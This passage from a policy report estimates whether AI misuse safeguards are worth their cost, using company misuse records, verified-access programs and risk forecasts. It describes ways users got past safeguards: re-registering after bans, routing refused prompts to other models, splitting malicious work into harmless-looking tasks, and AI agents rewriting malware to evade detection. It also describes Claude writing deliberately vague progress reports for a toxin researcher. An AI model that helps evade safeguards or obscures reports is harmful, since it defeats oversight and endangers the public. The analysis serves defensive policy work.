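Five of the cases concern biology. As far as Anthropic knows, it was the first company to publish evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make the chikungunya virus, which can cause weeks of severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade immunity. Research like this could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Their request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its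 models. The platform sent its traffic through US servers and used a service that kept no record of what users typed.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers block this kind of work on the stronger models, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help.

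The third case involved a reseller whose account served more than a dozen customers. For one of them, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for a study of how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, shut down the immune system. The classifier let the work through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same findings would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's defenses.

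The last two researchers used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, mostly for what they said were medical purposes. The classifier hardly interfered, because Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons. One of the two told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in progress reports for a national research program.

The first two cases are direct evidence about what blocked users do next. Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's developer also built a system that sent prompts to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. For these users, the share who succeed elsewhere (s) may be close to 100% on tasks that the other models can do. The bird flu researcher had to settle for a weaker model,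 so the safeguard prevented only the harm that depends on the difference between the models.

Getting a rate from these records is much harder. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An analyst can't multiply 35 by twelve to get a yearly number, since most projects last longer than a month. The search also provides no information about terrorist groups or lone individuals.

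### Attacks in which AI played a part

The cybersecurity records include real victims. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

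Criminals and spies did these things before they had AI, and Anthropic says AI has mainly increased their speed and scale. That can still matter a great deal in a break-even analysis. If a group can rob ten companies with AI in the time it would need to rob four without it, then 60% of its robberies depend on AI, even though the group could have carried out any one of them without it.

Some cases also show that misuse can succeed despite a high refusal rate. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building spying tools. But the user also split the work into harmless-looking web development tasks, which Claude refused less consistently, and ended up with a working toolkit. In Yemen, Claude's safeguards blocked many requests from a group developing guided weapons. The group still got help with guidance software and test-fired a rocket, though the test seems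 to have failed.

OpenAI and Google publish similar reports. In October 2025, OpenAI said that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up old methods. That report came well before GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence about current models. A month later, Google described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. While running, the malware used an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write its commands, so better safeguards on OpenAI's or Google's models would not have stopped it.

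AI has also played a small part in physical attacks. In January 2025, an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel injured seven people. Police said the attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given publicly available information and warnings. If so, refusing to answer would probably have made little difference, and an analyst should not count the whole loss as harm that a safeguard could have prevented.

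### What the records leave out

A company can count only the misuse it finds, but it could estimate how much it misses by comparing two detection methods, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations. Suppose classifiers flag 40 accounts for misuse and a separate search of payment and login patterns finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The search found 12 of the 40 flagged accounts, or 30%. If the two methods are independent, the 30 accounts it found are also about 30% of all accounts involved in misuse, so the total is about 100. The two lists contain 58 different accounts, which leaves about 42 that neither method found. The most careful users seem likely to evade both methods, in which case the true number is higher.

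None of the five biology cases was an attack, but eight months is too short to conclude much from that. At 95% confidence, no attacks in eight months is consistent with a rate of up to 4.5 a year. It would take 60 years without an attack to rule out a rate above 5% a year, the break-even point in the running example. Even then, the result would apply only to the rate with safeguards in place, while p is the rate without them.

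Deterred attackers don't appear in the records. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Perhaps the strong safeguards on those models kept attackers away. But Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the period ended, and attackers may have used it without Anthropic noticing.

The records also can't show what would have happened if a safeguard had not blocked a request. The chikungunya researchers might have finished their grant application a week later without Claude, or never have needed its help. To find out, a company could track what blocked users do next on its platform and share information with competitors about those who leave. Anthropic already shares some findings with other AI companies.

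### How verified access works

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that a classifier alone cannot both allow beneficial research in such areas and prevent harm, because it cannot reliably identify a user's intent. The company now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users.

Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same model with different safeguards, as earlier versions were, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but people have to apply for access to Mythos through one of two verification programs.

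The cybersecurity program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2. The table summarizes the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | What applicants must show | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organizations | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming software flaws | Identity, nature of the work, basic account security | None by default | 2 days |
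| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | The above, plus testing credentials or a record of such work, staff background checks and stricter account security | 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized | Organizations | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | The above, plus authority to test such systems and a need that the Red Team tier doesn't meet | 25 | None |

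Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized tier. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent in this tier. Members must generally let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

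Some of the rules protect against account theft. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen API key, a password that lets software use an AI model, for about three weeks. The Defense tier currently requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days, which would have cut the affiliates' access by at least two-thirds unless they could also steal the next key. The tier will no longer allow long-lived keys from December 15, 2026.

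The life sciences program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development. All its other safeguards stay in place.

OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals need an identity check, hardware security keys and extra account security, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who had not met the security requirements by September 1, 2026 would return to ordinary access. OpenAI also considers the applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Approved users can then turn on reduced refusals for a particular request. OpenAI says in *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* that it does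 not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI accepts only organizations that prove their identity and have a research purpose that fits their mission. Approved uses include developing vaccines, diagnosing disease and analyzing genomes. Applicants must attest to their controls against misuse by their own staff and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Most must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a use that breaks the terms. This gives them a financial reason to monitor their users, though few laboratories could pay for the damage a pandemic would cause. OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has a separate application.

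The program pages do not give figures for how many applicants the companies reject or how many approved users later misuse a model. An analyst would need both figures to estimate how much these checks reduce risk.

### How sorting users can reduce both kinds of error

A company that verifies some users can relax safeguards for them, which reduces false refusals, and tighten safeguards for everyone else, which stops more attackers.

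Suppose 10,000 legitimate specialists and 100 attackers use a model. With the same setting for every user, the safeguards block 40% of the specialists and 80% of the attackers. The company then introduces an identity check, which 80% of the specialists and 5% of the attackers pass. For verified users, it relaxes the safeguards so they block 10% of specialists and 20% of attackers. For everyone else, it tightens them to block 70% of specialists and 95% of attackers.

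| Group | Specialists | Specialists blocked | Attackers | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, single setting | 10,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Verified users | 8,000 | 800 | 5 | 4 |
| Unverified users | 2,000 | 1,400 | 95 | 5 |
| Everyone, with sorting | 10,000 | 2,200 | 100 | 9 |

Sorting cuts the number of blocked specialists by 45% and the number of missed attackers by more than half. The better detection is worth about $56 million a year if L is $1 billion a year, all attackers are equally dangerous, and half of the blocked attackers succeed elsewhere. This estimate excludes the benefit to specialists.

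Both improvements depend on who passes the check. Compared with a single setting, the company misses more attackers if more than 20% of them pass, and blocks more specialists if fewer than half of them pass. If only 5% of attackers pass, but they are the most skilled and account for 40% of L, the safeguards fail to stop 35% of the expected harm, up from 20% with the single setting.

The check also takes users' time. Anthropic says that its basic identity check typically takes less than five minutes, or under $5 of a user's time at $60 an hour. Avoiding one false refusal could save the user that much. Waiting for a higher tier can cost far more. If a firm has 20 testers who would each gain $500 a day from the less restricted model, a two-week review with ten working days costs it $100,000. Anthropic reduces this loss by giving applicants a lower tier while they wait, if they qualify for it.

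### What banks, DNA makers and cloud providers have learned

Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, at great expense. In a 2020 article, the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering rules cost businesses more than $300 billion a year and help authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds. If every dollar of criminal income represents a dollar of harm, the critical risk reduction is

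$300 billion / $3 trillion = 10%.

Interception accounts for only 0.1%, so deterrence would have to provide almost all of the rest. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime made a similarly low estimate in 2011, that authorities seized around 0.2% of laundered money. Both estimates rely on rough guesses about how much criminal money exists, and seizure figures don't count criminals who gave up or had to pay more to launder their money.

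Many businesses also don't do the checks properly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to verify their customers' identities, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none.

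Banking is a reasonable guide to how determined people get around identity checks, but a worse guide to how many attackers an AI company would catch. Transfers may look the same to a bank whether the money is legitimate or criminal, while an AI company can often read what the user is requesting. Banks also check nearly all their customers, whereas an AI company can limit detailed checks to the few who want dangerous capabilities.

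Makers of synthetic DNA are a closer comparison, because many of them compare ordered sequences with those of dangerous pathogens and verify that the buyer has a legitimate use for the DNA. However, the Belfer Center at Harvard points out that US rules do not bind all private providers, so attackers can look for one with weak checks.

Researchers at MIT tested this, with the FBI's knowledge, by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless separately, but a skilled person could have assembled them into the virus. AI can also help disguise such orders. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins and found that many of the new sequences got past screening software. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to work as toxins.

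An AI company has the same two weaknesses, since an attacker can go to a less careful competitor or split a project into harmless-looking pieces. DNA makers have some advantages, because they ship a physical product to an address and most of their customers belong to institutions. An attacker who can't get help from a company's AI model can download an open-weight model, but would find it harder to make long pieces of DNA at home. The MIT result suggests that, even with these advantages, a check that providers apply unevenly may stop few determined buyers.

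The US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks for cloud computing in January 2024. US cloud companies would have to verify the identities of foreign customers, including those who buy through resellers, and report some customers who train large AI models. The proposal followed years of attacks in which foreign hackers rented American servers to hide their location. It has no detection results because it is only a proposal, but it is the closest comparison for the evasion that Anthropic found. Several users Anthropic banned had reached Claude through rented US servers or resellers, so checks by cloud companies could help AI companies enforce their own. However, someone with a stolen American identity could pass as a domestic customer, whom the rule wouldn't require companies to verify in the same way.

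### Stolen identities and insiders

State-backed groups can defeat identity checks that are stricter than a photo and a selfie. According to US prosecutors, an Arizona woman used 68 stolen identities to help North Koreans get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the employers' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. An employer usually interviews a new worker and sees their work for months. An AI company that approves an account in two days has less evidence about who the user is, though it can monitor the account afterward.

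Verified people can also share or sell their access. The reseller in the smallpox-related case combined more than a dozen customers into one account, so an identity check on the account holder would have been nearly useless. Banks have the same problem with money mules, who open accounts under their real names and let criminals use them. A company can look for signs of shared access, such as one person who appears to work on a dozen unrelated projects around the clock.

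An insider can pass an identity check without a false identity. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial. Someone with his job would have passed a check on identity, employer and research purpose. OpenAI's requirement that organizations monitor their own staff addresses this problem more directly, but OpenAI has to trust the organizations to do it.

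Some users may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet program that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A researcher in that position who applied for access today could answer every question honestly, so the company would have to judge the institution, which is harder and more political than verifying the applicant's identity.

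### Researchers who cannot get verified

Checks on institutions work best for people at institutions that a US company already recognizes. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organizations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit international partners. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company. A virologist in a poorer country probably has a passport to prove her identity, but her laboratory may have neither such an agreement nor staff assigned to complete security forms.

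Sorting can make the safeguards worse for researchers like her. In the example above, the share of users blocked would fall from 40% to 16% in a group where 90% of people can get verified, but rise to 58% in a group where only 20% can. Some people in the second group work where new epidemics are most likely to start, so delays to their research could increase the expected loss everywhere. An analyst who counts only harm to Americans will miss most of the harm to these users.

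A country's income is also a poor substitute for checking the applicant. *Global Shell Games* found that firms in tax havens followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Companies could include more researchers by letting trusted universities, public health agencies or scientific societies vouch for them, and by helping small laboratories meet the account security requirements.

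### The price of privacy

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried the company would keep their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who people are and does not train models on it. Anthropic's vendor, Persona, may also use the data to improve its own fraud prevention.

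Identity records can be stolen even if a company promises to limit how it uses them. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers who broke into an outside vendor's system might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Suppose an AI company verifies 5 million people, the yearly chance of a breach that exposes all their records is 2%, and each person would lose $50 in time and trouble. The expected cost is $5 million a year. If the company checks only the 50,000 people who need restricted capabilities, the expected cost falls to $50,000 a year.

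This leaves out people who stop asking sensitive questions because they don't want their names attached to them. A company can limit that loss by asking for identification only when someone wants access to a dangerous capability, and deleting the documents soon after the check. Deleting the conversations is harder because the company needs them to detect misuse.

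## Forecasts and risk models: how likely an attack is and what it would cost

Company records can't show how often attackers would succeed with no safeguards (p), and nobody can measure the damage from attacks that have never happened (D), so an analyst has to estimate both by judgment. Some researchers break an attack into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. Others ask a panel of forecasters for the overall probability. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of early research on AI and biological attacks, describes the studies as nascent, often speculative, or limited in method and transparency. Researchers have stated their assumptions more openly in later estimates, but many of those assumptions are still guesses.

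### A model of epidemics started by lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, make and release a virus, causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model leaves out anthrax, larger groups and state weapons programs, so it covers only part of the expected loss from biological misuse.

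Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, multiplies six numbers:

- The number of people in the world with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. This comes from US statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the rest of the world.
- The share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory. Experts disagree strongly about this, so Righetti combines a survey, an earlier expert estimate and error rates from fields such as surgery. The estimate also depends on persistence. Righetti assumes that each time the required effort doubles, about half of the remaining attackers give up.
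- The share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. In one database of terrorist plots, 10 of 48 individuals who sought biological agents obtained them.
- The share who would try in a given year. Righetti starts from about two comparable cases in 30 years and from the frequency of plots against US presidents.
- The chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%.
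- The number of deaths in such an epidemic. Based on natural epidemics, Righetti uses a range of 100,000 to 10 million and an average of 2.5 million.

The model then estimates what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds without added safeguards. The first is met if AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates in a controlled trial who can make an influenza virus within three months. The second is met if AI helps such graduates in a trial write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory.

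The table shows Righetti's central values for three groups. If a cell has two values, the second applies once AI has crossed both thresholds. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
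| Could overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Attacks per 100 years | 0.6, then 1.2 | 0.16, then 3.4 | 0.05, then 1.0 |

The AI assistance raises the number of attacks from about 0.8 per century to 5.7. A fifth of attacks cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to about 1.1%.

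Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the attacks before AI crosses the thresholds and a fifth afterward. Most of the added risk comes from people with much less training, whom a refusal or a classifier is more likely to stop.

Nearly half of the increase depends on assuming that more people would try if they expected to succeed, and uplift trials don't measure whether they would. The second threshold doesn't change the numbers. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels out, because the people it newly enables would be less capable than those who can already make a virus.

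### The simulation and its reviewers

Righetti gives each parameter a range instead of a single value to show how uncertain it is. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values together, repeating this 100,000 times to produce a spread of results. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) then read a draft and gave their own estimates. The table shows the central estimates, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

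| | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, before the thresholds | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| Righetti, after both thresholds | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers, before the thresholds | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Reviewers, after both thresholds | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

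Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at $8.75 million each, for an added loss of about $100 billion a year. At $14.2 million each, the loss would be $170 billion. The reviewers' central estimates imply 6,000 additional deaths, which would halve the loss. Among the six experts alone, the median estimate rose less with AI, from 5,000 deaths a year to 7,000.

The central figures for deaths are medians, but a break-even calculation requires the mean, which is much higher because the ranges are so lopsided. If the simulated results are roughly log-normal, the mean is about four times the median, or about 50,000 additional deaths a year instead of 12,000. The mean depends heavily on the model's most pessimistic draws, so it makes sense to report both the mean and the median.

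The $100 billion also depends on AI crossing the thresholds. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models did not find a gain close to 10 points, although models have improved a great deal since. An analyst who thinks there is a 10% chance that today's models have crossed both thresholds should count a tenth of the added loss.

### A survey of experts and forecasters

In 2025, for its study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025.

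In the same survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if all three safeguards were in place: governments required leading models to be closed, companies protected those models against jailbreaks, and major economies required DNA makers to screen customers and orders.

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that these measures would remove 68% of the risk and nearly 90% of the increase caused by AI. The measures would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year worldwide, a benefit of about $12 billion if each prevented death is valued at $14.2 million. One company's classifier would provide only a small part of that benefit, because the full package also includes DNA screening and stops attackers from switching to an open-weight model.

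### Cyberattacks by type of attacker

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so a model of AI-assisted cybercrime can start from real losses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this total among five tiers of attacker and estimates how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it without extra safeguards.

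For each type of attack, they multiply the number of additional attempts, the share that succeed and the damage from each success. For example, they assume 80 million phishing attempts a year without AI. If AI adds 20% more, and 12% of the additional attempts succeed and do $10,000 of damage each, the added harm is

80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

| Attackers | Typical attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
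|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, low-skill | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Tier 2 | Email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Tier 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Tier 4 | Unknown software flaws, supply-chain attacks | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Tier 5, most capable | Critical infrastructure, national-scale attacks | $30 billion | about $0.01 billion |
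| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

All the dollar figures scale with the assumed annual cost of cybercrime. AI adds $13.6 billion if that cost is $100 billion and $135.8 billion if it is $1 trillion.

The division by tier is much weaker evidence than the total. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers for each tier to add up to $500 billion, and they describe the dominance of low-skill attackers as a modeling choice. They also assumed that AI doesn't benefit defenders. If defensive AI offset three-quarters of the added harm from the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

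Other choices make the estimate too low. The formula counts only additional attempts, although AI could also help existing criminals succeed more often. If existing phishing attempts succeeded 12% of the time instead of the assumed 10%, the estimate would rise by $16 billion. The tiny figures for the top tiers also look dated now that GPT-6.2 Astra has repeatedly broken into a simulated network with strong security.

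For tier 3, Anterola and colleagues used the rate at which Mythos Preview completed an attack on an easier simulated network, which was 6 times in 10. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives a success rate of 8.4%, which would reduce the amount tier 3 adds from $18 billion to $2.5 billion. They report the discrepancy but do not resolve it.

They also model safeguards, assuming that ordinary safety filters cut the added harm by 42%, from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion, and that limiting access to verified users cuts it by more than 99%, to about $0.3 billion. They recommend treating these percentages as targets for auditors to check. They calculate that safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the added harm to bring it below $1 billion a year, a benchmark they take from a California law. This benchmark is a maximum acceptable risk and is much harder to meet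 than a break-even test, which a safeguard costing $100 million a year would pass by removing 0.15% of the added harm.

### Asking insurers to price a disaster

Insurers, who price losses for a living, could estimate D. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose an exercise for AI disasters like the one in the US Treasury's terrorism insurance program. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses.

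All but the smallest insurers in the program have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The program costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, so an AI version would pay for itself if it occasionally prevented a bad decision about a $100 million safeguard.

Insurers' answers cover only insured losses, which are just part of the harm to society. They also depend on the scenario, so a government that picks dramatic scenarios will get a value of D that is too high for a typical attack. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriters are disciplined because they have money at stake. This is true of terrorism, since the law requires insurers to offer coverage, but it would be less true of AI disasters that nobody has insured.

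The Treasury's exercise also covers what an attack would cost but not how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that underwriters estimate probabilities as well as costs. It would keep the underwriters independent of the scenario writers, which is sensible because someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may come to find it likely. But underwriters have no record of AI disasters to work from, so their probabilities would be judgments like Righetti's.

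### How far to trust the forecasts

Experts have badly misjudged terrorism before. Righetti recounts a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq did set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, but no attack with such weapons caused mass casualties. Five years without one is weak evidence against a 50% forecast. At the same rate, however, the chance of twenty years without an attack would be only about 6%, so the estimate now looks much too high for mass-casualty attacks.

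A more recent test, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had a clearer outcome. Before the results of the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them. The table shows the median forecasts.

| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
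| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off. Even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate.

The same respondents put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The median expert in the first survey had predicted 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists, which it had already done by the time of the second survey. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a reason to doubt that experts know how much a given advance in AI should change their estimates. The 0.3% also includes laboratory accidents, which safeguards against misuse would do little to prevent.

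These forecasts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Righetti worked on the first survey, used it to set several of the model's parameters, and helped write the $500 billion estimate of cybercrime. The model's eleven reviewers had read Righetti's estimates before giving their own, and the five superforecasters among them had taken part in the same survey. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their eleven estimates is about as informative as the average of two independent ones.

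Multiplying guesses compounds their errors. Suppose each of six estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product could be off by a factor of about 15 in either direction, roughly the width of Righetti's 90% ranges. If all six are wrong in the same direction, perhaps because everyone making the estimates worries about AI, the product could be off by a factor of 729.

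Experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% based on a description of protections against jailbreaks, without evidence from attacks on a working system. An analyst should therefore take the share of risk removed (R) from adversarial tests where possible and use the survey only as a rough check.

Forecasters have good replies to some of these criticisms. A company that releases an AI model without estimating the risk has still made a judgment about it, but one that outsiders can't examine. Righetti published an interactive version of the risk model so that critics can replace any number they dislike. Explicit estimates also show where people disagree. Righetti points out that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models, and comparing their inputs shows why.

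Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median forecast of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts also became more similar, though this may partly be because they had seen one another's answers. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than experts did, but caution that the groups were small.

Forecasts can also be too low. AI matched top virologists years earlier than respondents to the first survey expected. Terrorism databases miss plots that the police never publicize. About eight US incidents involving the poison ricin have become public this century, but some of the experts Righetti interviewed believe the true number is more than ten a year.

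### Which side of the break-even point?

A break-even analysis can tolerate large errors in a forecast, because the analyst needs to know only whether the true value is above or below the threshold. For example, if the safeguard that costs a company and its users $100 million a year removes 20% of the risk, it breaks even at 35 expected deaths a year. The table shows how many additional deaths AI would have to cause worldwide for the safeguard to be worth its cost. The last column assumes that the analyst counts only American deaths and that Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, suffer a proportional share.

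| Share of risk removed | Counting all deaths | Counting only American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 a year | 830 a year |
| 2% | 350 a year | 8,300 a year |

If AI crosses both thresholds, the central estimates of additional deaths are 12,000 (Righetti), 6,000 (all eleven reviewers) and 2,000 (the six experts). All three exceed the break-even point in every case except the last, so in the other cases the safeguard is worth its cost whichever estimate is right. In the last case, the safeguard removes 2% of the risk and the analyst counts only American deaths. The safeguard is then worth its cost on Righetti's estimate but not on the other two, so better forecasts would be worth paying for.

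The analyst can treat doubt about the thresholds in the same way. If the analyst uses the experts' figure of 2,000 deaths and counts all of them, a safeguard that removes 20% of the risk is worth its cost when there is at least about a 2% chance that the models have crossed both thresholds. If the analyst counts only American deaths, the chance has to be at least about 41%, and people who have read the same trials could reasonably disagree about whether it is that high.

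Suppose a $100 million filter blocks 42% of the harm that AI adds to cybercrime, but 95% of the blocked attackers succeed some other way. The filter then removes 2.1% of the added harm, so it breaks even if AI adds about $4.7 billion in harm a year. In the model by Anterola and colleagues, this corresponds to total cybercrime losses of $35 billion. Their range for total losses is $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the filter would more than break even anywhere in it. But if AI adds only a tenth as many attacks as they assume, the break-even total rises to $350 billion, and whether the filter breaks even depends on where in the range the true figure lies.

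## A worked break-even calculation for four safeguards

Suppose a company sells a model that could help someone start an epidemic, and protects it with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and red-teaming. An analyst can calculate how large the expected yearly loss L must be for each safeguard to be worth its cost. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the calculation is mainly useful for finding out which guesses affect the result most.

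### The inputs

| Input | Starting value | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that refusal training stops | 50% | Assumed | 14% of machine-written jailbreak prompts |
| Attacks that classifiers stop | 80% | Assumed | 95% of the prompts that got past refusal training |
| Attacks that identity checks stop | 30% | Assumed | None |
| Effect of red-teaming | Classifiers stop 90% instead of 80% | Assumed | One redesign roughly halved the rate of serious jailbreaks |
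| Requests a day | 1 billion | Assumed | Measured: over 2.5 billion for ChatGPT |
| Share of requests wrongly refused | 0.1% | Assumed | Measured: 0.05% |
| Loss per false refusal | $5 | Assumed | Rough estimates from $1 to $35 for common cases |
| Yearly cost of identity checks | $100 million | Assumed | Under $5 of each user's time |
| Yearly cost of red-teaming and fixes | $50 million | Assumed | Roughly $350,000 for 1,700 hours of testing |
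| Blocked attackers who succeed another way | None, or 60% | Assumed | A few individual cases |
| L, higher values | $100 billion and $50 billion | Forecast | A risk model and its reviewers |
| L, low value | $1 billion | Assumed | None |

Better figures exist for the traffic and the false refusal rate. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that users were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. These figures give 1.25 million false refusals a day instead of 1 million. The two corrections nearly cancel, so the round numbers are good enough to start with.

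The test results for refusal training and classifiers are harder to use. The 14% and the 95% come from Anthropic's test of its first classifiers and measure the share of prompts blocked, not the share of attackers stopped. Because attackers can retry, 95% is probably too high. But many attackers are less skilled than a program built to produce jailbreaks, so refusal training may stop more than 14% of them. Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions using two methods that attackers use, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

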